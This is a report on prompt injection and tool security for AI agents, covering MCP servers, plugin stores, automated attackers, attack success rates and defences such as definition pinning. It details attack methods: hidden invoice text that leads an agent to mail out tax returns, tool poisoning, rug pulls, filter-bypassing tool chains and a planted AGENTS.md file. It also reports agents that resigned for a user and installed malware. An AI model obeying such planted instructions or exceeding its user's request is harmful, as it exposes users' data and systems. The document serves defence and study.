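3. The attacker uses this record to revise the injection and tries again, several times over, before settling on a final version. Reinforcement learning makes the attacker better at this over many rounds.
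4. OpenAI trains the agent on the attacks that still succeed, so that it learns to ignore the injected text and keep to the user's request.

One attack began with an email telling the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and resigned on the user's behalf instead.

The attacker has an advantage over outsiders because it can read the agent's private reasoning. OpenAI reports that the attacker found strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human testing or outside reports. That is a good reason to use such an attacker, but OpenAI gives no success rates before or after the retraining, so its account doesn't show how much safer the agent became.

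Anthropic trains its models in a similar way and does publish rates. *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* (November 2025) reports that during reinforcement learning, Claude is shown injections in simulated web content and is rewarded for recognising them and refusing to comply. *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that Anthropic adds every attack that succeeds against a current model to a library for training later ones. The attacks come from automated attackers, outside testers and monitoring of real use.

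In November 2025, Anthropic reported that an adaptive attacker with 100 attempts in each test environment had a 1% success rate against its browser extension running Claude Opus 4.5. In 2026, Anthropic tested the same model on stronger attacks from professional testers. Of the attacks that reached the model, 17.6% succeeded without further safeguards, and 16.7% succeeded with the best safeguards of November 2025. For Claude Opus 5, which had more of this training, 3.8% succeeded without further safeguards. The newer model seems more robust, but the older one also looked nearly safe until Anthropic tested it on stronger attacks.

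### Attackers who adapt to the defence

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr and colleagues (2025) tested twelve published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its own rules). Some of these defences relied on extra training. The team adapted its attacks to each defence, using reinforcement learning, random search, gradient-based optimisation and human testers. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

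Anthropic cites this paper as a reason not to rely on fixed collections of attacks, though it still uses one to compare models from different companies. Gray Swan, a security testing firm, built the collection from public competitions. In one, 464 people made 272,000 attempts on 13 leading models, and every model sometimes failed. The collection grew from 1,130 attacks in July to 1,804 in September. The table shows how often an attacker succeeds within one attempt and within 15.

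| Model | Edition | 1 attempt | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 3.1% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | September 2026 | 0.4% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 0.1% | 1.0% |

Gray Swan tested the Claude models without safeguards specific to prompt injection, while the endpoint for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, may have included some. The ranking is therefore fairly reliable. But Opus 5 did twice as badly in September as in July, probably at least partly because of new attacks.

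The number of attempts matters a lot. If each attempt had an independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be

$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

For GPT-5.6 Sol, this formula predicts 38% for 15 attempts, compared with the measured 20%. VentureBeat gives a more extreme example from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. When that model controlled a computer through its graphical interface, a single attack attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one in 200 would almost certainly succeed, but the measured figure was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. In a coding test, the same model resisted all 200 attempts. An average therefore hides the difference between tasks where attacks succeed quickly and tasks where the model resists repeated attempts.

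A low success rate per attempt can still be a problem, because an attacker can send the same email to thousands of people. If an injection had a 0.1% chance of working on each assistant that read it, it would work on about ten out of 10,000 assistants.

### A stronger attacker, and a fallback that muddied the results

Gray Swan also makes an automated attacker called Shade. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports how two versions of Shade did on 40 coding scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. Gray Swan trained the stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks. The table gives the share of all attempts that succeeded against models that could reason before acting. A probe is a detector that scans each tool result for injected instructions before the model acts on it.

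| Model | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.3% | 56.9% | 12.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.7% | 86.9% | 34.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.7% | 90.9% | 18.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.5% | 15.8% |

Opus 5 looked highly robust until someone built a stronger attacker. Without probes, that attacker broke Opus 5 in all 40 scenarios, and with probes it still succeeded at least once in each. Nasr and colleagues had found much the same pattern a year earlier.

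The rates for individual models need careful reading because a different model answered some of the requests. Anthropic runs a classifier that looks for dangerous cybersecurity requests and passes them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the test with the stronger attacker, the classifier passed on about 64% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1. All the successful attacks came through Opus 4.8, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

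This result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that Fable 5.1 can resist the whole set, because the classifier decided which requests it answered and may have diverted the most dangerous ones to the fallback. The fallback's weaknesses also matter because it is part of the product. A safeguard against misuse by the user had made the system easier for a third party to attack. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

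Anthropic considers the test "highly permissive" because the attacker trained on the same scenarios used in the test. Real attackers usually don't know the details of their target and may be detected if they try repeatedly. This argument is fair for a company's private system but weaker for a popular host, because an attacker can install a copy and practise on it.

Rates also depend on the kind of task. On Gray Swan's fixed collection, attackers with 15 attempts never succeeded against Fable 5.1 in the tool-use scenarios, but they succeeded 4.1% of the time when it controlled a graphical interface. The tool-use result is good news for open interfaces, although the collection doesn't separate familiar tools from new ones. (Fable 5.1 already has a successor, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced on 9 November.)

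In July 2026, Anthropic tested browser use by giving attackers ten attempts at each of 129 scenarios. Without safeguards, 31.5% of attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8, 29.7% against Mythos 5 and 3.7% against Opus 5. Mythos 5 was one of Anthropic's most capable models at the time, so a capable model isn't necessarily a robust one. Auto mode adds probes and a second classifier, which blocks potentially dangerous tool calls before they run. With auto mode on, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 or Mythos 5.

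Training has made injections much less likely to work, but no developer can guarantee a maximum success rate for new attacks. OpenAI considers prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". This is the main argument for adding defences that don't rely on the model's judgement.

### Should a model follow a tool's advice?

Training for flexibility may conflict with training for security, though this is an inference because separate experiments tested each. In Lv and colleagues' tests, models did well by switching tools when an error message told them to. OpenAI and Anthropic train their browser agents to disregard instructions in the content they read, and an error message that says "this tool is obsolete, use another one" is such an instruction.

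Suppose the illustrator's `read_invoice` returns an error: the `document` argument now requires the whole email thread, not just the invoice. The firm may have changed its software, or someone may have broken into its server to get the illustrator's correspondence. The message could be identical in both cases, so no amount of training on its wording would let the model tell them apart.

As a compromise, the model could trust a tool's messages about its own input format but not about other tools or the user's goals. It would then ignore an error message telling it to call `send_mail`. This wouldn't help with the email thread, because the message in that case is a request to change the format. The model would have to notice that the new format sends the firm much more private information and check with the illustrator first.

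The conflict is milder when the developer controls the tools, because it can update a tool's definition and retrain the model whenever it changes the tool. The model then has little reason to take instructions from a tool's output. User-added tools change without warning, and a model that ignored every message about a change would often get stuck. Neither OpenAI's post on Atlas nor Anthropic's on Claude in Chrome reports how often a trained agent ignores a genuine message from a tool, so it is hard to judge how much flexibility this training takes away.

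### Risks inside the training loop

A model being trained on tools has to use them before it can use them well. *A Unified Training Lifecycle for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Lyngkhoi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) openly describes the risk this creates in AgentTune, their software library for training and running such models. Two of AgentTune's built-in tools run whatever shell commands or Python code the model writes, with access to the same credentials, network and files as the training process. A half-trained model could delete the training data by mistake, or follow an instruction hidden in a document and send the credentials elsewhere.

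AgentTune can run a tool in a separate process to isolate it from the training process's memory. If that fails, the library runs the tool inside the training process by default. Lyngkhoi and colleagues recommend a remote sandbox for any tool or code that the developer doesn't trust.

One of AgentTune's default reward settings gives the same score to a well-formed tool call, a malformed call and no call. A model trained with that setting alone would get no signal about whether to call the tool.

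Continuing to train a model after release creates another risk. AgentTune can collect failed runs from a product in use, have a model diagnose each failure and write a better response, and retrain on the results. Anyone who can send input to the product can therefore influence the training data. A supplier who wanted the illustrator's assistant to approve inflated invoices might send many that caused failures likely to push the retraining in that direction.

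Before deploying a retrained model, AgentTune checks that it is more accurate than the old one on cases rebuilt from past successes, and that its tool use hasn't got worse. It doesn't check where the data came from. If an attacker has also influenced the test cases, the check may approve a model because it has learned what the attacker wanted. No step requires a person's approval. In the demonstration by Lyngkhoi and colleagues, accuracy rose from 33% to 100% on only six cases, and they didn't run the tool-use check. They describe these dangers as weaknesses of the design and report no actual attack.

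AgentTune also stores its records without removing personal details, so a customer's name, date of birth and income can end up in the training data. For the illustrator's assistant, the records would include any text the invoice firm's server had returned. If the company retrained on them, a tool it had never examined could affect how the next model behaved for all its customers, even those who had never added the tool.

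## What can go wrong when anyone can add a tool?

The illustrator who added `read_invoice` now relies on people the assistant's maker has never dealt with. The invoice firm's programmers wrote the tool's definition and code, and anyone who breaks into the firm's server could rewrite both. Suppliers write the documents the tool reads. Any of these people could be hostile, and the programmers could also do harm by accident.

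| Who is at fault | What an attacker controls | What the user wrongly assumes | Typical harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hostile author | The definition, the code and every result | The tool does what its description claims and nothing else | Theft of whatever the model passes to the tool, misuse of other tools |
| Someone who takes over the tool later | The same, from the takeover onwards | The tool is still the one the user checked | The same, among users who already trust the tool |
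| The author of data the tool fetches | Some of the text in a result | The model will treat the text as information only | Misuse of any tool the model can call |
| An honest author who wrote insecure code | The inputs to the faulty code | The tool limits what callers can make it do | Strangers read files or run programs on the tool's machine |

### Instructions hidden in a tool definition

The host puts every tool definition into the model's context, so a hostile author can use a tool's description to give the model instructions, an attack called tool poisoning. Suppose the illustrator adds a currency converter. Its description begins with an ordinary sentence, followed by an instruction to look up the client list and include it in an argument called `notes`. The host's menu might show the illustrator only the tool's name and that first sentence. The code might do nothing unusual except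 log its inputs, so a reviewer who read only the code could easily miss the attack.

A poisoned tool can do harm even if the model never calls it. Its description stays in the context while the tool is enabled, and may change how the model uses other tools, such as `send_mail`. Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues (2025) warn in *Systematization of Knowledge*, a survey of threats to MCP, that a malicious description can lead to unauthorised actions despite user approval checks.

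The survey also covers shadowing, in which an attacker registers a server or tool that mimics a trusted one and so receives calls meant for it. The attack works best on hosts that don't keep the names of different servers apart. An attacker could also write in a tool's description that it replaces an older tool.

Tools can interfere with each other even without an attacker. Langflow, an open-source program for building AI agents and workflows, stored the tools it discovered under only the display name of their MCP server. According to IBM's August 2026 security bulletin, *Langflow is vulnerable to information disclosure*, if two users shared a server process and gave their MCP servers the same name, the second user's workflow could reuse the first user's tool and receive data from the first user's server.

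Skills pose a similar problem to tool definitions. A skill is a set of written instructions, often with scripts attached, that an agent loads to learn how to do a task. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, has a public marketplace for skills, and users of Claude Code and Codex can add them too. Tech Newsday's *Researchers warn AI coding agents can be manipulated through hidden skill files* reports that the security company Snyk confirmed 76 malicious payloads in skill repositories in 2026. These were real uploads, not researchers' demonstrations. The figure covers skill repositories in general, so we can't calculate a rate for OpenClaw's marketplace from it, and it doesn't show how many people ran the payloads.

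Skills are in one way harder to check than tool definitions, because a legitimate skill consists of instructions to the model. Such an instruction would look out of place in the description of a currency converter. Google Cloud observes that the instruction files coding agents read "do not need to contain exploit code to be security-relevant".

### Fifteen clean versions of postmark-mcp

A tool that was safe when the user added it may become unsafe later, because its definition and code can change. Gaire and colleagues call this a "rug pull". The tool's author may have planned the change from the start, or someone else may have gained control of the server or the author's account.

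The postmark-mcp package is a real example of this kind of attack. Someone published it in 2025 on npm, a public registry of JavaScript software. It let an AI assistant send email through Postmark, an email-sending service for companies. Postmark states that it had nothing to do with the package and hadn't published an MCP server on npm at that point. According to Koi, the security company that discovered the attack, the developer had copied the code from Postmark's public repository.

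The first 15 versions of the Postmark-MCP package worked as promised. Version 1.0.16, which ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates to 17 September 2025, added one line of code that blind-copied every outgoing email to a server the developer controlled. This could expose password resets, invoices and internal memos.

The model could not have detected the extra recipient, which existed only in the tool's code. It called the tool to email one recipient, and the tool sent the email and reported success. Even a model perfectly resistant to prompt injection would have made the same calls, because none of them was a mistake. A careful review of version 1.0.15 wouldn't have helped either.

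Koi's estimate of the damage is rough, as it admits. It starts from 1,500 downloads a week, guesses that a fifth were in active use, counts these as 300 organisations and supposes that each sent 10 to 50 emails a day. That gives 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails a day. ThaiCERT puts the downloads before the package's removal at just over 1,643 in total, so 1,500 can't have been the weekly rate for long. Neither source gives a number of confirmed victims. (Koi also sells a product that watches packages for such changes.)

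After Koi contacted the developer, the package disappeared from npm, but this didn't remove the copies people had already installed, which could keep forwarding email.

### An invoice with a second reader

For the illustrator, an attack could come from someone who has no connection with the invoice firm. It would run like this:

1. The attacker emails an invoice that looks normal. White text on a white background contains instructions for any AI assistant that reads it.
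2. The illustrator asks the assistant to enter this month's invoices in the ledger, and the model finds the email with `search_mail`.
3. The hidden text reaches the model along with the rest of the invoice, and the model mistakes it for part of the job. It calls `read_file` on the illustrator's contracts and tax returns.
4. It calls `send_mail` with their contents, addressed to the attacker.
5. It writes the invoice into the ledger, as the illustrator asked, and reports that it has finished.

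Each call fits its tool's input format, and the host runs it with the illustrator's credentials, so the attacker doesn't need to learn a password or break into a computer. This makes the assistant a confused deputy. Removing `send_mail` would close this route, but the file contents could still leave in the `document` argument of `read_invoice`. They would then go to the invoice firm instead of the attacker.

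A closed product that can read email, open files and send messages has the same weakness, even without user-added tools. If the invoice is ordinary text, the model reads the hidden instructions in the output of `search_mail`, before it calls `read_invoice`. If the invoice is a scanned image that only `read_invoice` can decode, the instructions arrive in that tool's result. Each added tool may bring in text from more strangers or provide another way to send data out.

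The strongest models described earlier rarely fell for a single injection in tool-use tests, but attackers do better when the instructions look like part of the task. Help Net Security's *Hidden instructions in README files can make AI agents leak data* reports a test with README files, which explain how to set up a software project. Researchers added a step that resembled normal setup, such as synchronising files. Agents sent sensitive data to an outside server in up to 85% of cases, though the typical rate was lower. An agent can't simply ignore every instruction in a README, because it is supposed to follow the file when setting up a project.

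The effects can also outlast the conversation. If the hidden text gets the model to save a note in a file that the assistant reads every morning, the assistant will read the instructions again the next day, even without the invoice. Gaire and colleagues call this context poisoning and warn that it can spread from one tool or agent to another through shared files.

### An instruction file in the Downloads folder

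Coding agents such as Codex and Claude Code look for an instruction file in the folder where the user starts them. An `AGENTS.md` file, for instance, might describe how a project's programmers like to test their code. The agent treats this file as guidance from the user, on the assumption that the user controls the folder.

On 22 October 2026, Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* reported an attack that exploited that assumption. The company's monitoring software had stopped a coding agent on a customer's machine from installing `function-color`, an npm package already known to be malicious. The agent was following an `AGENTS.md` file in the customer's Downloads folder. The file was 13 KB and looked like ordinary engineering guidelines, according to VPNLab's *AGENTS.md in Downloads hijacks Codex and Claude Code* (2026). Near the end, it presented installing the package as tool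 setup to do before the user's task.

Forever then built a web page that saves such a file to a visitor's Downloads folder without asking. Forever ran the customer's actual file with Codex in an isolated virtual machine, where Codex fetched and ran the malicious package. VPNLab reports that this happened in more than 90% of attempts. Forever also reproduced the attack on Claude Code.

The file on the customer's machine was a real attack, and Forever stopped it before the package's code ran. Forever showed delivery through a web page only in its own demonstration. Nobody knows how the customer's file got there. It could have come in an archive that the customer downloaded and unpacked, for example. The claim in the post's subtitle that attackers are dropping these files "From the Web" goes further than the evidence.

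Forever estimates that about half of its customers run a coding agent in the Downloads folder. It gives the same share for companies whose employees use coding agents at all, so one of the two may be loosely worded. VPNLab adds that Claude Code alone had started more than 1,300 sessions there on the customers' machines.

Forever argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because the agents work as designed. This seems too generous to the hosts, which could refuse to load instruction files from Downloads or show the user any file added since the last session. *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (Marc David, 2026) leaves the precaution to users, advising them never to start an agent in a folder they don't control.

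The agent in this case already had a shell and got its instructions on what to install from a stranger's text, without any user adding a tool. A host that users can extend with text files must therefore determine who wrote the text the model is about to follow, much as a host that accepts tools must.

### Langflow and the honest mistake

An author can leave a tool open to strangers without meaning to. People build workflows in Langflow, which can offer them to other AI applications as MCP tools. On 28 October 2026, IBM, which handles reports of flaws in Langflow, disclosed four. The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (2026) reports that two scored 9.8 out of 10 for severity and could be exploited without an account. One let an attacker bypass the login, and the other let an attacker run code. A third allowed someone with a low-level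 account to make Langflow's built-in assistant produce code that ran commands on the server. The fourth exposed stored credentials to people with an account.

*MCP as the New Attack Surface* (Trent, 2026) explains how the two critical flaws work together. Langflow had an automatic login for developers' convenience, which was on by default and let a stranger get a session with full administrator rights. The stranger could then list the tools that Langflow offered through MCP, use them to build a workflow containing their own Python code, and have the server run it. Such servers often hold keys to AI models and passwords to a company's internal systems, so the damage could spread beyond Langflow.

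This attack goes directly to the server and doesn't depend on a language model misinterpreting anything, so neither better safety training nor a user checking every tool call would prevent it.

IBM attributed one of the October flaws to an incomplete fix to the automatic login. Its August bulletin *Langflow is affected by multiple authentication bypass, path traversal, authorization* describes another incomplete fix, which left Langflow treating some MCP callers without credentials as the superuser. IBM's *Langflow is affected by security vulnerabilities in Model Context Protocol features*, also published in August, lists weaknesses in how Langflow checked the commands and settings for its MCP connections.

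By early November, Trent knew of no confirmed attack that had used the flaws disclosed in October. Metasploit, a public collection of tools for testing attacks, had by then added a module for the login bypass, though the module only lists a server's tools and runs no code. Langflow's history suggests that operators shouldn't wait for an attack before acting. In *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability*, Arghire (2026) reported on 1 September that attackers were using an earlier flaw that let them run Python code without an account. The Hacker News counts six Langflow flaws in the US government's catalogue of flaws known to have been exploited.

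Version 1.13.0, released on 22 October, fixes all four October flaws and turns automatic login off by default. The code included a warning that the old setting was only for development, but that does little to help operators who never read the code.

### Flaws in ten thousand servers

Langflow is one large product and might be unusual. Zha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Smith in Action*, looked for similar mistakes across a large part of the MCP ecosystem. Between April and July 2025, they collected 17,972 project records from GitHub and four MCP marketplaces. After removing dead links, duplicates and projects without tools, they had 10,121 servers with 90,200 tools.

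The researchers assumed that the servers' developers were honest and that the attacker was an outsider who could call the tools but not change them. The study therefore measures developers' carelessness and can't show how many servers are malicious.

Their scanner, SCAN-MCP, works in three stages:

- It finds the code behind each tool and extracts the parts that the tool uses.
- A language model marks where untrusted input enters and where the code does something risky, such as writing a file or running a command. It also proposes pairs of tools in which one could feed or enable the other. Fixed rules discard any chain that lacks an untrusted starting point or a risky end, or that involves more than four tools.
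- The model writes a test for each remaining flaw and predicts a visible effect, such as a new file.

To check the predictions, the researchers drew a random sample of 100 servers, balanced by marketplace and programming language, and tested all 150 reports for those servers in isolated virtual machines. They counted a flaw as confirmed only if the predicted effect occurred.

| Type of flaw | Reports on all 10,121 servers | Reports on the 100 sampled servers | Confirmed in the sample |
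|---|---|---|---|
| Within one tool | 18,701 | 130 | 105 |
| Across a chain of tools | 8,422 | 20 | 19 |

The researchers confirmed 124 of 150 reports, or 83%, with a 95% confidence interval of 77% to 89%. Some of the other 26 may also be real, since the researchers couldn't test cases that needed a login or storage service they didn't have.

About a third of all reports in the corpus concerned access that was too broad, such as a tool that could read files outside its own folder. Another third concerned injection, in which a caller's input runs as a command.

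### Two safe tools, one unsafe pair

Chains of tool calls matter most for open interfaces because nobody can find them by checking tools one at a time. In one confirmed case, a server offered `execute_command`, which blocked dangerous commands, and `write_file`, which only saved text. The filter in `execute_command` checked the wording of a command but not the contents of any file the command ran, so an attacker could save a forbidden command in a script with `write_file` and then run the script with `execute_command`.

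Another chain used three browser tools. The first opened an attacker's web page, the second clicked a button for choosing a file, and the third uploaded a private file from the user's computer. Each of these actions is normal for a browser tool.

To check whether the chains were necessary, Zha and colleagues reset the machine for each of the 19 confirmed chains and tried the final tool alone, with several kinds of input. The predicted effect never occurred. The chains came from only nine of the 100 servers, so they seem to cluster in servers whose tools happen to combine badly.

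A set of *n* tools has

$$n(n-1)$$

ordered pairs, which is why the work grows quickly. The illustrator's four original tools make 12 pairs, and adding `read_invoice` raises the number to 20. SCAN-MCP looks only at tools within one server. It would miss a chain between `read_invoice` and `send_mail`, which come from different companies, and an open host makes exactly such combinations possible.

Taking 83% of the 27,123 reports, or about 22,000, would not give a reliable count of flaws, partly because the sample underrepresents chains. They make up 13% of its reports but 31% of those in the corpus. Servers with at least 50 tools produced almost a third of the corpus's chain reports but none of the 20 chain reports that the researchers tested. Several reports may also stem from the same mistake in the code.

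However, SCAN-MCP misses many flaws. When the researchers switched off its filters, it produced far more false alarms but also 44 more confirmed findings on the same 100 servers, for a total of 168. A scanner from Tencent found 43 confirmed single-tool flaws that the standard version of SCAN-MCP missed.

It can also be unclear what counts as a flaw. One of the paper's cases is a terminal server with a tool that runs any command it receives. A test can confirm this behavior, but the tool's author may have intended it. Whether it is dangerous depends on who can call the tool and which machine it runs on. The maker of a widely used browser server at first told Zha and colleagues that the file-upload chain was outside the project's security scope, but an update fixed it about two weeks later.

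### Should the protocol prevent this, or the host?

In a similar but larger dispute, OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* accused Anthropic in April 2026 of building a critical vulnerability into MCP itself.

The official MCP software kits start a host's local servers by running a command from a configuration. OX found products that let outsiders influence this configuration, for example through a web form or a prompt injection. An attacker could then substitute another command, and the kit would run it.

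OX lists ten affected products, three of which had a patch. In demonstrations, its researchers ran commands on six live services and got a harmless test package into nine of eleven MCP registries. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector* quotes them describing the services as belonging to "real companies with real paying customers". OX's upper estimate is 200,000 vulnerable instances. A product that uses the kits is at risk in this way only if a stranger can reach its configuration.

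According to OX, Anthropic replied that the behaviour was expected and declined to change the protocol's architecture. Anthropic considered the way the kits start programs a secure default and said that developers who use the kits are responsible for checking the input.

Anthropic has a point. A host has to run a program to start a local server, and a software development kit has no way to check whether the command came from the computer's owner or from a stranger's web form. Only the product's developer knows that. Programming languages also include functions that run any command they receive, and few people consider those vulnerabilities.

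OX can answer that when ten products contain the same mistake, the default probably invites it. One change to the kits would reach many products as they updated, whereas separate repairs depend on each team noticing the problem. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post that takes OX's side, lists the four changes OX proposed:

- The kits would start only programs declared in a manifest and would no longer accept arbitrary commands.
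- They would block high-risk programs by default.
- Developers would have to switch on a clearly labelled dangerous mode before building commands from changing input.
- Marketplaces would require a security manifest signed by a developer whose identity they had verified.

OX found that attackers could bypass such a list in Upsonic, one of the ten products, by using `npx`, an approved program that downloads and runs other programs. Verified identities would have shown that postmark-mcp was an impostor, but Koi describes its developer as a software engineer who used his real name, so a signature alone wouldn't have revealed the extra line of code.

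The case for the dangerous-mode switch is the strongest. The kit wouldn't have to trace where a command came from, and developers with a good reason to build commands from outside input could still do so. The switch would mainly help honest developers who hadn't thought about the risk, much as turning off automatic login helps Langflow's operators. OX seems to be right on this narrow question, even if "critical vulnerability" is a strong term for a default that is safe when developers use it carefully.

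None of the four changes would protect the illustrator from the invoice. The illustrator chose to run every program involved in the attack, and every message between those programs follows the protocol. The invoice firm's server never handles the tax returns, and the mail tool has no way to determine why it is sending them. Only the host handles both the stranger's text and the outgoing email, so it is the natural place to stop the attack.

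## How can a system decide which tools to admit?

A host's first chance to prevent harm is when someone asks to connect a tool, before the model has called anything. The illustrator can't judge the invoice firm's code, so they need someone else to check it. A platform such as ChatGPT can review each tool before listing it, or an employer can keep its own list of approved tools. An open registry offers much less assurance, since it lists almost anything and verifies little beyond the publisher's name.

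### The plugin store of 2023

OpenAI began with platform review, in which it checked the plugins developers submitted against its rules and listed those that passed. The plugins' code stayed on the developers' own servers.

Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner (2023), in *LLM Platform Security*, examined the 268 plugins in the store on 6 June 2023, along with a few later ones. They read each plugin's manifest and the list of requests its server accepted, then installed and tried out the suspicious ones.

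| What the plugin was in a position to do | Plugins |
|---|---|
| Manipulate users, for example with skewed recommendations | 37 |
| Harvest users' data | 35 |
| Take over a user's account with another service | 27 |
| Capture every request on some topic | 14 |
| Capture requests meant for another plugin | 12 |
| Take over the ChatGPT session | 6 |
| Take over the user's computer | 2 |

These plugins were able to do harm, but the study doesn't show that any of them did. Iqbal and colleagues point out that bugs or poor design could explain what they found.

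ChatSSHPlug, a plugin for managing remote computers, asked users to type their password or private key into the chat. The store listed two plugins called Upskillr with identical code, hosted by different developers. AMZPRO, a plugin for writing product descriptions, instructed ChatGPT to reply only in English, and ChatGPT did so for the whole session even if the user never called the plugin. Expedia's description instructed the model to use Expedia for any travel question. ChatGPT used Expedia without asking which plugin the user preferred, even when two rival travel plugins were also enabled.

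Some plugins broke OpenAI's existing rules. OpenAI banned plugins from putting instructions to ChatGPT in their responses, but responses from the AI Agents plugin had a field called `instructions`. Another plugin's description had spelling mistakes, despite a rule about correct grammar. The spelling mistakes were harmless, but a reviewer who missed them might also miss a hidden instruction. According to Iqbal and colleagues, OpenAI had assigned one person to review all the published plugins.

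The researchers didn't submit a malicious plugin, because it might have hurt real users, so their study can't show how often the review would have stopped a deliberate attacker. OpenAI replied that the issues posed no security risk to the platform. That reply overlooks much of the risk to users, since a plugin that collects passwords can seriously harm them without affecting OpenAI's systems.

### Closed in 2024, back in 2025

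OpenAI stopped new plugin conversations on 19 March 2024 and ended existing ones on 9 April, according to its developer forum notice *Plugin Store and New Chats With Plugins*. Its stated reason, quoted by KnowTechie, was the popularity of GPTs, customised versions of ChatGPT that could also call outside services. Gizmodo reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had earlier said plugins lacked "product market fit". Neither explanation involves security, so the closure isn't evidence that OpenAI considered reviewed third-party tools too dangerous.

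According to Alpic's *In ChatGPT Codex merge OpenAI combines apps and plugins*, they returned in December 2025 as apps built on MCP, and the app directory became a plugin directory for both ChatGPT and Codex in July 2026.

The review now asks for much more. OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin* tells developers to verify their identity and to prove control of their server's domain by posting a code there. For a plugin with an MCP server, they also supply a video, five test cases in which the plugin should work and three in which it should decline. If the plugin needs a login, they provide a test account with sample data. Several rules in OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* match the flaws of 2023 closely:

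| Found in 2023 | Rule now |
|---|---|
| ChatSSHPlug asked for passwords and private keys | Plugins may not collect passwords or other credentials |
| Two developers offered the same Upskillr plugin | No copycats or impersonation, and no plugins that mainly serve as unofficial connectors |
| AMZPRO changed how ChatGPT replied | Definitions may not override the platform's instructions |
| Expedia claimed every travel question | Definitions may not steer the model towards or away from other plugins |
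| Some plugins received the user's whole conversation | Tools may not request the full conversation history |

OpenAI already had rules in 2023, so better rules alone prove little. The larger change is that OpenAI now keeps checking tools after publication. It scans each hosted server daily and compares the server's tools with their published definitions. According to OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements*, a deleted tool disappears from the directory at once, and a new tool stays unavailable until it passes automated checks. If a definition changes, users keep the old version until the new one passes.

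This is quicker for developers than the earlier system, which required a new submission for every change. But a changed description may now go live without anyone reading it. Developers can also rescan on demand and see what the scanner flagged, which helps honest developers fix mistakes but would help attackers find wording that passes. Attackers would have to do this under a verified identity, which should deter some of them.

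### The employer's list and the open registry

A company that uses ChatGPT can approve MCP servers that OpenAI has never reviewed. According to OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT*, only the workspace's owners and administrators can publish a server to colleagues, and the company is responsible for checking that it is safe. ChatGPT then keeps a "frozen" copy of the tool definitions. When an administrator on an Enterprise or education plan refreshes the list, ChatGPT marks changes against the old text and leaves new tools switched off at first.

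An administrator can consider things that OpenAI can't, such as whether the company has a contract with the invoice firm. But the administrator also has to keep checking the tool, because calls can start to fail if the firm changes how it works, and ChatGPT doesn't notify the administrator.

The official MCP registry checks that publishers control the names they use, but by design it leaves security scanning to the sites that host the servers' code and to the marketplaces that build on its data. Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry* describes a catalogue, still in preview in July 2026, that stores information about servers but none of their code. To publish as `io.github.alice/weather-server`, a developer must log in to GitHub as alice. A name based on a web domain requires proof of control over the domain.

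The registry's maintainers remove malware, spam, illegal content and servers that don't work. They keep servers with security vulnerabilities, and Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy* advises users to "assume minimal-to-no moderation". This is reasonable for a catalogue meant mainly for marketplaces, but a host would be wrong to treat a listing as approval. A listing for postmark-mcp would have carried its developer's namespace instead of Postmark's, which might have warned a user who knew to check.

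| | Reviewed directory (ChatGPT) | Employer's list (ChatGPT workspace) | Official MCP registry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves a tool | OpenAI | An administrator | Nobody |
| What they check | Publisher, domain, definitions, test cases | Whatever the administrator chooses | Publisher's name, ownership of the package |
| A definition changes | Automated checks come first | Waits for an administrator | Left to the marketplace or host |
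| Code changes on a remote server | Takes effect at once | Takes effect at once | Takes effect at once |

### How to pin a definition

Pinning means recording exactly what someone approved and refusing anything else. A host can do this for `read_invoice` in five steps:

1. It fetches the definition and shows a reviewer the full text, including the descriptions of the arguments.
2. After approval, it writes the definition in a standard form, with the fields in a fixed order, so that a harmless difference in layout doesn't count as a change.
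3. It computes a cryptographic hash of the result and stores it with the server's identity, the tool's name and the approved text.
4. Each time it fetches the server's tool list, it computes the hash again before the model reads anything.
5. If the hashes match, the definition goes to the model. If they differ, or the tool is new, the host withholds the definition and sends the reviewer both versions.

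In symbols, with $d_0$ the approved definition, $d_t$ the one that arrives later and $H$ the hash function, the host accepts $d_t$ only if

$$H(\mathrm{canon}(d_t)) = H(\mathrm{canon}(d_0))$$

where canon puts a definition into the standard form. A common choice for $H$ is SHA-256, which turns a text of any length into a 256-bit number. Changing one character gives a completely different number, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that share one. The hash only reveals that something has changed, so the host needs the stored text to show what.

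The host should also pin anything else from the server that the model reads automatically. ChatGPT, for instance, reads a server's general instructions alongside its tool definitions.

Gaire and colleagues describe proposals for signed tool definitions, which would show who wrote a definition. But a signature doesn't replace the hash, because a firm that turned hostile could sign its new definition too.

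### The same definition with different code

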